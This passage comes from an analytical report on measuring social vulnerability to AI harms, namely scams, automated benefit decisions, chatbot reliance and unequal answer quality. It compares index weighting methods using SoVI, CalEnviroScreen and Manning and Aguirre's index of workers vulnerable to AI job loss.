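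Most of the tools made decisions about old people, disabled people or people with mental health problems. This finding mostly reflects exposure, because these groups are the main users of the programmes where the tools operate. It does not show that they are more likely to suffer from a wrong decision. Advocacy groups also brought some of the lawsuits, and they tend to choose clients whom a court will see as vulnerable. Two of the lawsuits appear in both litigation databases, so the 12 entries cover only ten suits.

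The study is more useful on adaptive capacity. When tools for doctors' own use worked badly, the doctors complained and the suppliers withdrew most of the tools. Patients, by contrast, had to sue. Courts often stopped state systems fairly quickly because cutting care for vulnerable people violated their rights, but private insurers' tools stayed in use longer. A patient's prospects therefore depend partly on who runs the system and whether a lawyer takes the case, neither of which is recorded in census tables.

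Poverty raises exposure to AI systems because many programmes that use them are open only to people with low incomes. It also makes a stopped payment harder to cope with. An index that uses the poverty rate to measure both exposure and ability to cope will count poverty twice. It will also miss pensioners on comfortable incomes whose insurer uses a tool to predict their recovery.

Kevin De Liban writes in *AI Means ‘Oh No’ for Low-Income Americans* that AI decides some key aspect of life for 92 million low-income people in the United States. The figure comes from his organisation, TechTonic Justice, which defines low income as less than twice the federal poverty line. That is roughly the total number of Americans below that income threshold, so the figure seems to count all low-income people, on the assumption that AI affects each of them somehow. The assumption may well be true, but the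 figure cannot help an index distinguish one low-income person's exposure from another's.

### Emotional reliance on chatbots

A lonely person may start talking to a chatbot because it is always available and rarely disagrees. The danger is that the conversations replace time with other people, or that the person turns to the chatbot in a crisis and nobody else notices.

In 2025, Fang, Liu and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks, by text or one of two kinds of voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. In every group, participants who used the chatbot more ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. However, the researchers didn't assign how much people used it, so heavy use may be a result of loneliness as well as a cause.

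The experiment also suggests better indicators than demographic ones. Participants with a stronger tendency to become attached to others were lonelier, and those who trusted the chatbot more were more emotionally dependent on it. Short questionnaires can measure both traits, but no census records them.

Disaster indices would probably identify the wrong groups as vulnerable to this harm, because the older and less educated people they usually count as vulnerable are less likely to use chatbots. In a Pew Research Center survey of about 5,100 US adults in early 2025, 58 per cent of those under 30 had used ChatGPT, compared with 10 per cent of those aged 65 and over. Around half of college graduates had used it, compared with 18 per cent of those with no education beyond high school. Use has grown since then, and the gaps may have narrowed. The survey also counted anyone who had ever tried ChatGPT,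 so it does not measure reliance. A pensioner who talks to it every night may be at more risk than a graduate who uses it for spreadsheets all day.

### Worse answers for some users

Some models have given less accurate answers to users who appear to have little education or weak English. If one of these users asks about a drug dose or an eviction notice, they may get a wrong answer, have no way to check it, and act on it.

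A population can have low exposure to a harm but high sensitivity to it. According to the Pew survey, people with less schooling were less likely to use ChatGPT, so fewer of them would have received a bad answer. But those who did use it may have received worse answers on average. As more people with little schooling start using chatbots, total harm could rise even if the models don't get worse.

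Language is an equally difficult indicator to use. The CDC SVI counts people with limited English because they may miss an evacuation warning. A chatbot that translates well could make them less vulnerable to floods and many other harms. But the same people might get worse answers when they write in English or in a language the model handles poorly. An index for this harm therefore needs error rates by language as well as the number of speakers. Limited English is also a poor indicator of who is exposed to scams aimed at a language community. The FBI has warned of criminals who pose as health insurers and Chinese police to target Chinese speakers in the United States, some of whom presumably speak fluent English.

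### Candidate indicators and their sources

The table sets out indicators for the four harms. Most of the exposure data are incomplete or private.

| Harm (unit) | Exposure | Sensitivity | Adaptive capacity | Data available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation scams (person) | Scam calls and messages received | Savings within reach of one transfer; share of savings lost | A trusted person to check with; a bank that delays unusual transfers | FBI and FTC complaints by age; victim surveys; census figures on older people living alone |
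| Decisions on benefits or care (caseload) | Enrolment in a programme or insurance plan that uses such a system | Share of income or daily care that depends on the decision | A human who can reverse it; payment during an appeal; legal aid | Enrolment figures; court records; appeal statistics where agencies publish them |
| Emotional reliance (user) | Time spent in personal conversations with a chatbot | Loneliness; tendency to become attached; trust in the chatbot | Friends and family; access to mental health care | Surveys; experiments; companies' usage records, mostly unpublished |
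| Worse answers (user and task) | Use of chatbots for medical, legal or financial questions | Error rate for the user's language and way of writing; cost of a mistake | A professional or well-informed friend who can check the answer | Surveys of AI use; tests of models; census figures on language and education |

The FBI also publishes state tables of AI-related losses, with a separate set for people over 60. Researchers could use them to make a rough map of reported losses by state, but not by census tract.

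### Demographic proxies or direct measures

Age, poverty and language are proxies, useful in an index only because they tend to correlate with other factors, such as large savings or dependence on a benefit. Direct measures record the factors themselves. For the two housing benefit claimants whose payments stopped, direct measures would include whether a human could reverse the decision, how long an appeal took, and whether payments continued during the appeal.

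Critics object that proxies label whole groups. AARP, a US organisation for older people, surveyed 1,696 adults in 2026 and found that 41 per cent of those aged 50 and over had been victims of fraud at some time, compared with 35 per cent of younger adults. An index that marked everyone aged 50 and over as vulnerable would mislabel the 59 per cent who had never been victims and miss the nearly half of all victims who were under 50. The six-percentage-point gap may also mean little, since older people have had more years in which to be defrauded.

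Such labels can do damage. A bank that delays every transfer by customers over 70 will stop some fraud, but it will also treat competent adults as if they couldn't manage their own money. The FTC tries to avoid this in its education campaign for older people by treating them as part of the solution to fraud and asking them to pass on what they know. This fits the complaint data, in which most older people who reported a fraud had not lost anything to it.

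Direct measures also show what an agency can fix. For example, it can keep paying claimants while it hears their appeals, but it cannot change their ages or quickly raise their incomes.

The usual argument for census data is that direct data hardly exist, while the census covers the whole country and is free to use. De Liban writes that agencies and businesses often have no duty to disclose that they use AI, so claimants may not know that software made the decision. Mansi and Riedl had to collect their cases from litigation trackers and press reports. Collecting data directly from claimants would also mean asking about their savings, health and family ties, which many people would rather not discuss with a benefits office.

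Some direct measures are also hard to interpret. Suppose an agency reverses 5 per cent of appealed decisions. Its software may be accurate, or its appeal panel may approve whatever the software produced. Similarly, a low number of appeals could mean that few decisions were wrong or that few people managed to appeal. An independent review of a random sample of decisions, including those nobody appealed, would show which explanation is right, but somebody has to order and pay for it.

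Surveys of what people fear do not make up for the shortage of data on actual harm. Gajavalli, Koizumi and Hasan (2025), in *What's Privacy Good for?*, asked 400 students about 14 possible harms from AI that infers personal traits, either to predict who will drop out of a course or to choose job candidates. Women, older participants and non-white participants were more concerned overall. The answers also depended on the setting. For example, students expected biased decisions if AI used their creativity or motivation to predict dropout, but not if it used the same traits in hiring. Such surveys can help researchers choose which harms to investigate, but people who expect harm may not suffer it, and worried people may take more care to avoid it.

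Proxies seem good enough for deciding where to focus, such as which agency's caseload to audit first or where to hold fraud workshops, but they are not good enough for deciding how to treat a particular person. Once an audit has produced direct measures, those should replace the proxies.

### One index or several

A general index needs indicators that consistently raise vulnerability or consistently lower it across all harms, or nearly all. Savings, for example, protect a benefit claimant whose payments stop, but they raise the amount a fraudster can steal. If an index scores savings as −1 for benefit decisions and +1 for scams and then adds the two, savings have no effect on the total, although they matter a great deal for both harms. Age has a similar problem, since scams take the most money from older people, while most chatbot users have been young.

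Cutter's view that vulnerability is a general condition holds for some of the indicators on the list. A trusted relative can question a suspicious call, help with an appeal, notice that someone has withdrawn into talking with a chatbot, or check the chatbot's advice. Legal help is useful in at least some cases of each harm. Savings also indicate lower vulnerability to each harm if they are counted only as a means to recover, and not as money at risk. But the evidence for these shared indicators is thin. LaRubbio and colleagues studied only scams, Mansi and Riedl studied only health care, and neither study compared people who had help with similar people who did not.

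Separate indices for different harms therefore suit AI better than a single index, though they should share a few indicators of money, legal help and social ties. Of the four harms, those from benefit and care decisions are the best place to start, because the agency or insurer already has a list of everyone its system affects. An index of emotional reliance would have to wait until chatbot companies share their usage records or a large survey measures reliance itself.

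## Weighting and combining the indicators

The city that stopped the two claimants' payments now wants to audit its software's decisions and has to choose where to start. It scores three groups of claimants from 0 to 1 on exposure, sensitivity and lack of adaptive capacity, with 1 as the worst score. The software makes almost every decision about group P, but few people in P depend on the benefit. Group R seldom encounters the software but lives on the benefit, and group Q is somewhere in between. To rank the groups, the city needs a weight for each dimension, which is a number that sets how much it counts, and a rule for combining the scores. Two rules are common:

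Weighted average = w₁E + w₂S + w₃L

Weighted geometric mean = E^w₁ × S^w₂ × L^w₃

E, S and L are the three scores, and the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ add up to 1. With equal weights, the geometric mean is the cube root of the three scores' product. For P, that is the cube root of 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.7, or 0.501.

| Group | Exposure | Sensitivity | Lack of adaptive capacity | Plain average | Geometric mean | Average with exposure's weight doubled |
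|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.600 | 0.501 | 0.675 |
| Q | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.567 | 0.565 | 0.575 |
| R | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.633 | 0.574 | 0.550 |

The plain average ranks the groups R, P, Q, and the geometric mean ranks them R, Q, P. Doubling the weight of exposure relative to the others (0.5, against 0.25 for each) gives P, Q, R, which moves R from first to last. P overtakes R once exposure's weight passes 0.37, a little above the 0.33 it has under equal weights. With the geometric mean and weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, Q can come first.

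### Adding or multiplying

In a weighted average, a low score on one dimension offsets a high score on another at a fixed rate. If exposure has a weight of 0.5 and sensitivity 0.25, a rise of 0.1 in exposure cancels a fall of 0.2 in sensitivity. In a geometric mean, the rate depends on the scores, and a very low score pulls the result down sharply, which is why P, with a sensitivity of 0.2, drops from second place to last.

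Multiplication makes sense for exposure, because software can't wrongly cut the benefit of someone who never applied for one. A group that scored 0 for exposure and 0.9 on the other two dimensions would have a plain average of 0.6, the same as P, but a geometric mean of 0. Multiplication causes problems, however, when a zero is an artefact of the scale. The CDC SVI's percentile ranks give the tract with the least poverty a 0 even if some of its residents are poor, and multiplying by that zero would make the tract's overall score 0 regardless of its other indicators.

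The ranking from a geometric mean also depends on whether the index counts strengths or weaknesses. The United Nations has used a geometric mean since 2010 in the Human Development Index, which covers health, education and income, so that high incomes can't fully make up for bad schools. In an index of weaknesses, a single strong point can make a group look fairly safe. If the city scored strengths instead, by subtracting each figure in the table from 1, the geometric means would be 0.288 for P, 0.431 for Q and 0.276 for R. P would then rank as more vulnerable than Q, whereas the original geometric means ranked Q as more vulnerable than P. A plain average gives the same ranking whether the index counts strengths or weaknesses.

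A mixed rule avoids some of these problems. The city could average sensitivity and lack of adaptive capacity, then multiply that average by exposure, which gives 0.405 for P, 0.330 for Q and 0.240 for R. This treats dependence on the benefit and lack of savings as partly interchangeable, but makes exposure a precondition for harm. It is probably the best of these rules for choosing where to start an audit, as long as exposure is a real proportion, such as the share of decisions the software makes.

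### Equal weights

Equal weights are the default. Cutter and colleagues used them for SoVI's components, and Manning and Aguirre use them in their index of workers vulnerable to AI job loss. They are easy to explain and hard to criticise as biased. When evidence is thin, they may also distort the results less than confidently chosen weights that turn out to be wrong.

Equal weights are still a value judgment. In the city's table, they imply that 0.1 more exposure matters as much as 0.1 less ability to cope. Someone also has to decide what to weight equally. Minority status makes up a sixteenth of the CDC SVI if the variables count equally, but a quarter if the themes do.

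The way indicators are weighted and combined can make a large difference, as California's CalEnviroScreen shows. The state uses this tool, which ranks census tracts on 21 variables for pollution, health and social disadvantage, to direct public money to disadvantaged neighbourhoods. In *Mitigating Allocative Tradeoffs and Harms in an Environmental Justice Data Tool* (2024), Huynh, Chin and colleagues rebuilt the tool from public data and varied its design. Their preprint, *Potential for allocative harm in an environmental justice data tool* (2023), gives the details.

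CalEnviroScreen averages its variables within four groups. The health group has three variables (asthma, heart disease and low birth weight), so each counts for a third of it, while the socioeconomic group has five, so each counts for a fifth. There is a medical reason to add cancer and kidney disease to the health group, since pollution may contribute to both, but doing so would reduce low birth weight's share of the group from a third to a fifth. Low birth weight disproportionately affects Black infants, and Huynh and colleagues found that with this change, tracts with large Black populations would lose their designation as disadvantaged.

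Equal weights also count correlated indicators more than once. If an index gives a third of the weight each to poverty, low income and living alone, poverty effectively gets two thirds. In CalEnviroScreen, how strongly a variable correlated with the others explained 96 per cent of the differences in how well it predicted a tract's designation. Education alone predicted designation with an accuracy of 0.91, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while pesticide use scored 0.52. Heavy pesticide use therefore does little to get a farming community designated unless its tract also scores badly on many of the other variables.

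An AI index would have the same problem, because low savings, lack of a lawyer and weak English often go together. The analyst can drop near-duplicates, or average them into one indicator before combining it with others. But two correlated indicators aren't necessarily duplicates. Older people are more likely to live alone, for example, but having nobody to ask about a suspicious phone call could be dangerous at any age. Whether both indicators should count depends on how the harm happens, which a correlation can't show.

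### Statistical weights

Principal components analysis, which SoVI uses, combines correlated indicators into a smaller set of uncorrelated components. An analyst can then weight each component by its share of the variance. Anyone with the same data and settings will get the same weights. But this method gives more influence to variables that are correlated with others, whether or not they make anyone's losses worse.

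Fekete (2009), for example, applied factor analysis, a closely related method, to data on German counties and obtained three indicators of vulnerability to river floods: fragility, socio-economic conditions and region. Region may well be a strong pattern in German statistics, but that alone is not a reason why a flood would hurt someone more.

Another way to set the weights is item response theory, which test designers use to work out how much each exam question reveals about a pupil's ability. *Social vulnerability metric SVM as a new tool for public health* applies it to US zip codes, with social statistics in place of exam questions and vulnerability in place of ability. The researchers then compared the scores with death rates, COVID-19 vaccination and emergency visits for asthma. This comparison can expose a bad index, but the weights came from the social statistics, not the health outcomes.

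### SoVI in 21 versions

The best-known criticism of SoVI is about how its statistical method affects the weights. In *Evaluating social vulnerability indicators*, Spielman, Tuccillo and colleagues (2020) recalculated the index over different areas while keeping every county's data the same. They used 28 variables, mostly from census surveys for 2008 to 2012. One version covered the whole country, ten covered one FEMA region each, and ten covered one state each, such as California or Texas, except for one that covered a cluster of New England states. They then compared how the national, regional and state versions ranked the counties in each state or cluster.

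The same place could get "strikingly different results" from the same data, although the rankings should have been nearly identical if SoVI measured a stable property of a county. Both steps of the method contribute to this, because the z-scores depend on the average and spread of the included counties, and principal components analysis finds new components for each set of counties. An official in California comparing Fresno's vulnerability with San Diego's could therefore get a different answer depending on whether the analysis includes Nebraska.

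Spielman and colleagues also found that increases in variables that should raise vulnerability, such as unemployment, often lowered the SoVI score. They cautioned against using SoVI in policy.

Smith, Holler and Heo (2023), in *Reproduction of Spielman et al.'s 2020 Evaluation of the Social Vulnerability Index*, reran the analysis. They matched the national scores of all 3,143 counties to two decimal places, along with every score in the state versions. They also found that the original code had left Alaska and Hawaii out of their FEMA regions, and that the table of expected directions was misleading because it ignored sign changes the code had already made to variables such as income.

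The notebook's output makes it possible to see the weights that SoVI gives to individual variables. Since each component is a weighted sum of the variables, so is their total. These are some of the net weights for the national version, calculated from the coefficients in the notebook's unweighted edition:

| Variable | Change in SoVI for a rise of one standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Young children and older people | +0.76 |
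| Women | +0.74 |
| Jobs in services | +0.65 |
| Poverty | +0.34 |
| No high-school diploma | +0.14 |
| Asian residents | −0.09 |
| Unemployment | −0.15 |
| Black residents | −0.27 |
| Mobile homes | −0.37 |

The variables have unequal weights even though the components have equal ones. The share of women in a county has more than twice the weight of poverty. Nobody chose this weighting, and few people would defend it. Four of the 28 variables, all shown in the table, have the wrong sign.

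Unemployment shows how this happens. It raises the score through two components, with a coefficient of 0.20 in the one to which it contributes most and 0.09 in the other. Its coefficients in the remaining six are small and negative, but they total −0.44. Because all components are weighted equally, unemployment lowers the score overall. SoVI's recipe leaves the sign of each component to an analyst, whereas Spielman and colleagues' code set the signs automatically. That difference could matter for some variables, but an analyst couldn't easily correct unemployment this way, because its main component already has the right sign and reversing any other component would also reverse every other variable in it.

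Smith and colleagues tried weighting the components by their shares of the variance, which should help because it shrinks the minor components. But the code in version 1.1 of their notebook multiplies the scores of the first eight counties in the file by the eight variance shares, instead of multiplying the eight components, so its weighted county rankings don't test the idea. Applying the variance shares to the national coefficients above gives a mixed result. Unemployment now raises the score, and mobile homes now raise it very slightly. The share of Asian residents still lowers it, and the share of Black residents still barely lowers it.

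Schmidtlein, Deutsch and colleagues, including Cutter, had tested SoVI's stability twelve years before Spielman's paper, in *A sensitivity analysis of the social vulnerability index* (2008). They recalculated the index for South Carolina at several geographic scales and with fewer variables, then built 54 versions each for Charleston, Los Angeles and New Orleans. The choices of method that most changed the scores differed between cities, but the broad interpretation of the index stayed fairly stable.

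The two studies are compatible because the general pattern of which areas are vulnerable can hold under many changes of method, even as individual counties move far up or down the list. The evidence supports using SoVI to describe broad patterns, as the University of South Carolina recommends when it suggests three to five classes. Small differences in rank are too unreliable to decide funding, such as giving money to the county in 40th place and none to the county in 41st.

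### Experts and affected people

Experts can set the weights. In one method, each expert divides 100 points among the indicators. In another, experts compare two indicators at a time, and their answers are used to calculate the weights. Experts can draw on knowledge that no dataset contains, such as how often an appeal panel overturns the software's decisions. For AI harms with few records, their judgment may be the only evidence available.

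The weights an expert panel chooses depend on who is on it. Software engineers may stress error rates, while welfare lawyers may stress the right to appeal. Experts also tend to score indicators by their general importance, but a weighted average requires trade-offs between indicators, such as how much more exposure would be as bad as a given loss of savings, and few people can readily judge that.

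People who live with the system know things that experts miss. The man who lost his flat could have told the city that the advice centre's opening hours clashed with his shifts. The National Academies' *Constructing Valid Geospatial Tools for Environmental Justice* (2024) describes CalEnviroScreen as a model for community collaboration, with extensive consultation of both community groups and technical experts. Consultation also gives people affected by a ranking some say in it.

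But the same man would probably miss the consultation too, for the same reason. When funding depends on the ranking, those who do attend have an incentive to favour weights that help their own neighbourhood. People's worries can also be a poor guide to what will hurt them.

A weight usually combines a factual judgment with a value judgment, and it helps to separate the two. How much a lack of savings raises the chance of eviction after a wrong decision is a factual question, and researchers and caseworkers should know more about it than claimants do. Claimants' views should count for more than a statistician's on how bad an eviction is compared with a year of anxiety, because that is a question of values.

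### Weights from observed harm

If there are good records of who suffered harm, an analyst can estimate the weights from them. A regression finds the combination of indicators that best predicts the recorded harm:

Harm = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + error

Each x is an indicator, and its coefficient b becomes its weight. An indicator that has no relation to harm once the others are in the equation gets a weight near zero, and one that unexpectedly predicts less harm gets a negative weight. Of these methods, only this one derives the weights from the harm the index is supposed to predict.

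The weights are only as good as the records used to estimate them. In the FBI's figures, poor states mostly report lower fraud losses per resident than rich ones. A regression on those figures would probably give poverty a negative weight and direct fraud prevention to people with large savings. That might be right if the aim is to save dollars, but not if it is to prevent hardship. Recorded benefit appeals would be just as misleading, because they omit people who missed the deadline to appeal. Counting incidents instead of dollars requires weighting them by severity, which is again a value judgment.

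Correlated indicators can also make regression weights unstable. If nearly everyone without savings also lacks legal help, the analyst can't tell from the regression which of the two matters, and a few extra cases may shift most of the weight from one to the other. The analyst has to test the finished index on cases that weren't used to set the weights, since any regression will fit its own data reasonably well. This requires more good records of AI harms than anyone seems to have. An independent review of randomly sampled benefit decisions, followed by interviews with the people who received wrong ones, could produce enough records for a single agency.

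Until such data exist, a reasonable approach is to start with equal weights on a few indicators that don't duplicate each other, ask experts and claimants what is wrong with them, and check how much the ranking changes under the alternatives.

### When a ranking decides who gets money

That last check matters most when a ranking has a cut-off. California designates the top 25 per cent of tracts in CalEnviroScreen as disadvantaged and reserves a quarter of the proceeds from its carbon market for them. Huynh and colleagues compared tracts just above and just below the cut-off and estimated that designation raised a tract's funding by 104 per cent. Over four years that came to $2.08 billion for 2,007 tracts.

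They then varied three choices by replacing percentile ranks with z-scores, averaging the two main scores (for pollution and for the population's characteristics) instead of multiplying them, and adding health variables. Two options for each choice make eight versions of the tool. Of the 8,035 tracts, 16.1 per cent, or about 1,300, changed designation in at least one version, which is a large share when only a quarter of tracts qualify. A single change can move fewer tracts, as switching to z-scores moved 5.3 per cent. Trying more versions could have raised the total but not lowered it.

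The rule for combining scores can determine which tracts qualify for money. One tract scored 9.2 for pollution and 4.3 for its population's characteristics, and another scored 6.5 and 6.1. Multiplying the scores gives 39.56 for the first tract and 39.65 for the second, so only the second qualified. Averaging them gives 6.75 and 6.3, which would rank the first tract higher. Both methods are defensible. Huynh and colleagues think averaging may suit the data better. The case for multiplying is that pollution does more damage to people who are already ill or poor, so the importance of each score depends on the other.

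Percentile ranks also understate extreme pollution. The typical gap between the 60th and 80th percentiles was 0.6 standard deviations, and the gap between the 80th and 99th was 2.6, but both change a tract's rank by almost the same amount.

Huynh and colleagues combined all three changes in an alternative model. Only the top quarter of tracts qualify under any version, so some would have gained designation while others lost it. The team estimated that the 400 tracts that would have gained it missed out on about $632 million over four years. On average, the alternative favoured tracts with more people of colour living in poverty, but it designated fewer tracts with large populations of colour overall. Measuring lung disease with survey data instead of emergency visits for asthma would have helped tracts where at least 30 per cent of residents were born abroad, possibly because some immigrants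 use emergency rooms less.

Someone could exploit this flexibility. When Huynh and colleagues searched for the settings that would most help or hurt one political party, they could raise the number of designated tracts in its districts by up to 39 per cent or cut it by up to 34 per cent. They found no evidence that anyone had done this. Outsiders could run this test because California publishes the tool's methods, but they could not run it on a vulnerability index that a private insurer or benefits agency kept secret.

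### Publishing a range of ranks

A single rank does not show the effect of these choices. *Uncertainty analysis* measures how much the ranks vary when the choices change, and *sensitivity analysis* identifies which choices cause the variation. *Social Vulnerability Indices* (Tate, 2012) used both to compare the main index designs. Indices that first group their indicators into themes, as the CDC SVI does, were most sensitive to the weights. Indices built like SoVI were most sensitive to the choice of variables and the scale of the map. An AI index with separate scores for exposure, sensitivity and adaptive capacity also groups its indicators into themes, so its maker should test the weights first.

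Tate's *Uncertainty Analysis for a Social Vulnerability Index* (2013) uses a Monte Carlo method, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. The analyst lists the defensible options at each stage, including the indicators, scaling and weights, along with a plausible range of measurement error for each figure. A computer then repeatedly draws a random combination, builds the index and records each place's rank. After a few thousand runs, each place has a distribution of ranks.

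The analyst can publish each place's median rank with the range that covers, for example, 90 per cent of runs. If there is a cut-off, the share of runs in which a place qualifies is more useful. A tract that makes the top quarter in 98 per cent of runs is a safe choice, while one that does so in 55 per cent qualifies only slightly more often than not. In CalEnviroScreen, a tract at the 75th percentile, exactly on the cut-off, could typically vary by 44 percentile ranks between versions, compared with 18 for a tract at the 95th percentile.

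Across the plain average, the geometric mean and the average with extra weight on exposure, the city's three groups have ranks ranging from 1 to 3 for P, 2 to 3 for Q and 1 to 3 for R. The index can't reliably order them, and the city would learn more from the nine original scores. But a group that scored higher than the others on all three dimensions would rank first under any weights and either type of mean.

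The width of a range depends on which options the analyst considers defensible, and every version can share the same mistake. None of the versions of CalEnviroScreen includes indoor air pollution, for example, so a tract with dangerous indoor air could have a narrow range and still be ranked wrongly.

An agency can also take the uncertainty into account when it allocates funding. California now accepts a tract's designation under either the current or the previous edition of CalEnviroScreen, which Huynh and colleagues estimate makes the results 40.7 per cent less sensitive to modelling choices. Adding their alternative model as a third way to qualify would bring the reduction to 71 per cent. More tracts would then share the same money, but one extra model would increase their number by only about 10 per cent. Huynh and colleagues also suggest tiered funding, or a lottery in which a tract's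 chances depend on its score and how uncertain that score is. Either would keep a difference of 0.09 in a product of two scores from deciding whether a neighbourhood gets full funding or none.

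## An index of workers vulnerable to AI job loss

Researchers have come closer to a finished vulnerability index for job loss than for any other harm from AI. In *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, Manning and Aguirre (2026) scored 356 US occupations, which employ 95.9 per cent of the workforce, on adaptive capacity, meaning how well their workers could cope with losing their jobs. They then compared these scores with each occupation's exposure to AI, and called an occupation vulnerable if it had both high exposure and low adaptive capacity.

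The AI exposure of an occupation is the share of its tasks for which AI has relevant capabilities. Manning and Aguirre used ratings that Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024, which estimate whether a language model as capable as GPT-4 could at least halve the time a task takes. A task counts in full if the model could save that much time alone, and as half if it would need extra software. A job with ten tasks, of which three count in full and four count as half, has an exposure of (3 + 2) / 10, or 0.5.

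Exposure does not necessarily mean job loss. If software doubles the speed of a firm's accountants, the firm could employ half as many or take on twice as many clients.

### Four measures of adaptive capacity

**Net liquid wealth** is everything a worker owns apart from homes, businesses and vehicles, minus unsecured debts such as credit card balances. Manning and Aguirre took the median for each occupation from a Census Bureau survey for 2022 to 2024. Savings let people search for longer instead of accepting the first offer, although Manning and Aguirre acknowledge there is little evidence that this leads to better pay. The index uses the logarithm of wealth and treats anything below $1 as $1, so the gap between having nothing and having $1,000 counts as much as the gap between $1,000 and $1 million.

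**Skill transferability** measures how closely an occupation's skills match those that other jobs require. The data come from O*NET, a Labor Department database that rates how important various skills and activities are in each occupation. For occupation i, the formula is:

Tᵢ = Σⱼ(Nⱼ × sᵢⱼ × (1 + gⱼ)) / Σⱼ(Nⱼ × (1 + gⱼ))

Nⱼ is the number of people in occupation j, sᵢⱼ is the similarity between the two skill profiles, and gⱼ is the officially projected employment growth in j from 2024 to 2034. Suppose there are only two other occupations, with a million workers each. One has a similarity of 0.9 and will shrink by 10 per cent, and the other has a similarity of 0.6 and will grow by 20 per cent. Transferability is then (0.81 + 0.72) / (0.9 + 1.2), or 0.73. It would be 0.75 without the growth rates, so even quite large projected changes make little difference.

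**Local job density** is the number of workers per square mile in the urban areas where an occupation's workers live, again expressed as a logarithm. It counts workers in all occupations, since a laid-off clerk may find work in a different one. The figures come from Lightcast, a labour market data company.

**Age** is the share of workers aged 55 or over, taken from the American Community Survey. Manning and Aguirre cite a 2017 study by Henry Farber, which found that Americans who lost their jobs at 55 to 64 were 16 percentage points less likely to find new work than those who lost them at 35 to 44.

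### From four measures to one score

Manning and Aguirre first replaced values below the 1st percentile or above the 99th with the values at those percentiles. They then turned each measure into a z-score, reversed the sign for age, and averaged the four with equal weights. An occupation with z-scores of −0.6 for wealth, −0.4 for transferability, −0.2 for density and +0.4 for its share of older workers (reversed to −0.4) would average −0.4. Finally, they converted the averages into percentiles of the workforce. A score of 0.75 means an occupation's average worker has more adaptive capacity than 75 per cent of US workers. The method combines SoVI's z-scores with the CDC SVI's final ranking.

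The index weights its four measures equally, but some influence it more than others. The correlations in the paper imply that the average z-score correlates at about 0.67 with wealth but only −0.25 with the share of older workers. Workers tend to have more savings in occupations with many older workers, so the two measures partly cancel out.

### Who counts as vulnerable

Exposure and adaptive capacity are positively correlated (0.502). Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million work in occupations with above-median adaptive capacity, such as marketing manager and information security analyst. Another 6.1 million, or 4.2 per cent of the workforce, are in the bottom quarter for adaptive capacity. If exposure and capacity were unrelated, this group would have about 9.3 million workers.

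Most of the 6.1 million workers do clerical work. The largest groups are 2.5 million office clerks, 1.7 million secretaries and administrative assistants, and 831,000 medical secretaries. About 86 per cent are women, according to Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, a summary for the Brookings Institution.

The reassuring correlation between exposure and average capacity depends heavily on wealth. The published figures imply that it would be about 0.30 without wealth and about 0.57 without age. In *Discussion of “AI Exposure and the Adaptive Capacity of Workers”*, which comments on a September 2025 draft, the economist Dimitris Papanikolaou (2025) questioned the exclusion of housing, the main form of saving for many households. He also argued that the weights should reflect evidence about how much each characteristic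 helps people withstand job loss.

### Why another version has 3.3 million

The number of workers counted as vulnerable depends heavily on the cut-off for adaptive capacity. Office clerks (0.22), medical secretaries (0.23) and insurance sales agents (0.24), who together number 3.8 million, fall just below the cut-off of 0.25. Lowering it to 0.20 would reduce the total to 2.3 million, while raising it just above 0.30 would add receptionists and some smaller occupations, for a total of 7.4 million.

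The page for the same study in a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) book gives very different figures from the January 2026 working paper:

| | Book page | Working paper |
|---|---|---|
| Occupations | 300 | 356 |
| Share of workforce covered | 91.9% | 95.9% |
| Highly exposed workers | 34.7 million | 37.1 million |
| Of these, above-median capacity | 23.9 million | 26.5 million |
| Of these, low capacity | 3.3 million (2.5%) | 6.1 million (4.2%) |

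The book page probably describes an earlier draft. An occupation needs at least 15 respondents in the wealth survey to be included, and the working paper combines three years of that survey to get larger samples. If the version on the book page used fewer years, that could explain the 56 missing occupations, though neither abstract gives a reason.

Those occupations cannot explain the whole difference. The working paper has only 2.4 million more highly exposed workers, but its low-capacity group is 2.8 million larger and its above-median group is 2.6 million larger. If both versions use the same cut-offs, the number of highly exposed workers between the 25th and 50th percentiles of capacity fell from 7.5 million to 4.5 million. So some occupations must have crossed a cut-off, either because of new data or because adding occupations shifted the percentiles. Office clerks alone could account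 for most of the increase in vulnerable workers.

The draft that Papanikolaou discussed also counted many customer service workers as vulnerable. The working paper's list of the 15 highly exposed occupations with the lowest capacity does not include them.

The broad pattern is more stable. In both versions, exposure and capacity rise together and the vulnerable group is mostly clerical, and Manning and Aguirre report that these findings largely hold when the index is built in other ways. That supports paying attention to clerical workers, but the 6.1 million figure is too uncertain to use for a programme's budget.

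### A score of zero

For a chart, the paper also combines the two halves into a single score:

Vulnerability score = √((1 − adaptive capacity) × exposure)

This is the geometric mean of exposure and lack of capacity. For secretaries, it is √(0.86 × 0.59), or 0.71.

| Occupation | Exposure | Adaptive capacity | Score | Among the 6.1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreters and translators | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.76 | No |
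| Secretaries and administrative assistants* | 0.59 | 0.14 | 0.71 | Yes |
| Legal secretaries | 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.69 | No |
| Office clerks | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.62 | Yes |
| Financial and investment analysts | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.07 | No |
| Marketing managers | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0 | No |

*Except legal, medical and executive.

Interpreters have a higher score than secretaries because their exposure is very high, but they are not among the 6.1 million because their adaptive capacity is slightly above the cut-off.

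Marketing managers score zero because the formula multiplies percentile ranks, which gives the occupation ranked highest for capacity a score at or near zero however badly its workers would cope. A marketing manager with no savings would still suffer from losing her job. A plain average of exposure and lack of capacity would give marketing managers 0.30. Manning and Aguirre use the score only to shade the dots on their chart, and it isn't suited to much more.

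### Little difference between places

Manning and Aguirre also calculated the share of workers in vulnerable occupations for 927 metropolitan and smaller urban areas. The share is highest in college towns such as Laramie, Wyoming, and Stillwater, Oklahoma, and in state capitals such as Springfield, Illinois, and Frankfort, Kentucky, where universities and state governments employ many clerks. It is low in technology centres such as San Jose (2.9 per cent) and Seattle (3.1 per cent).

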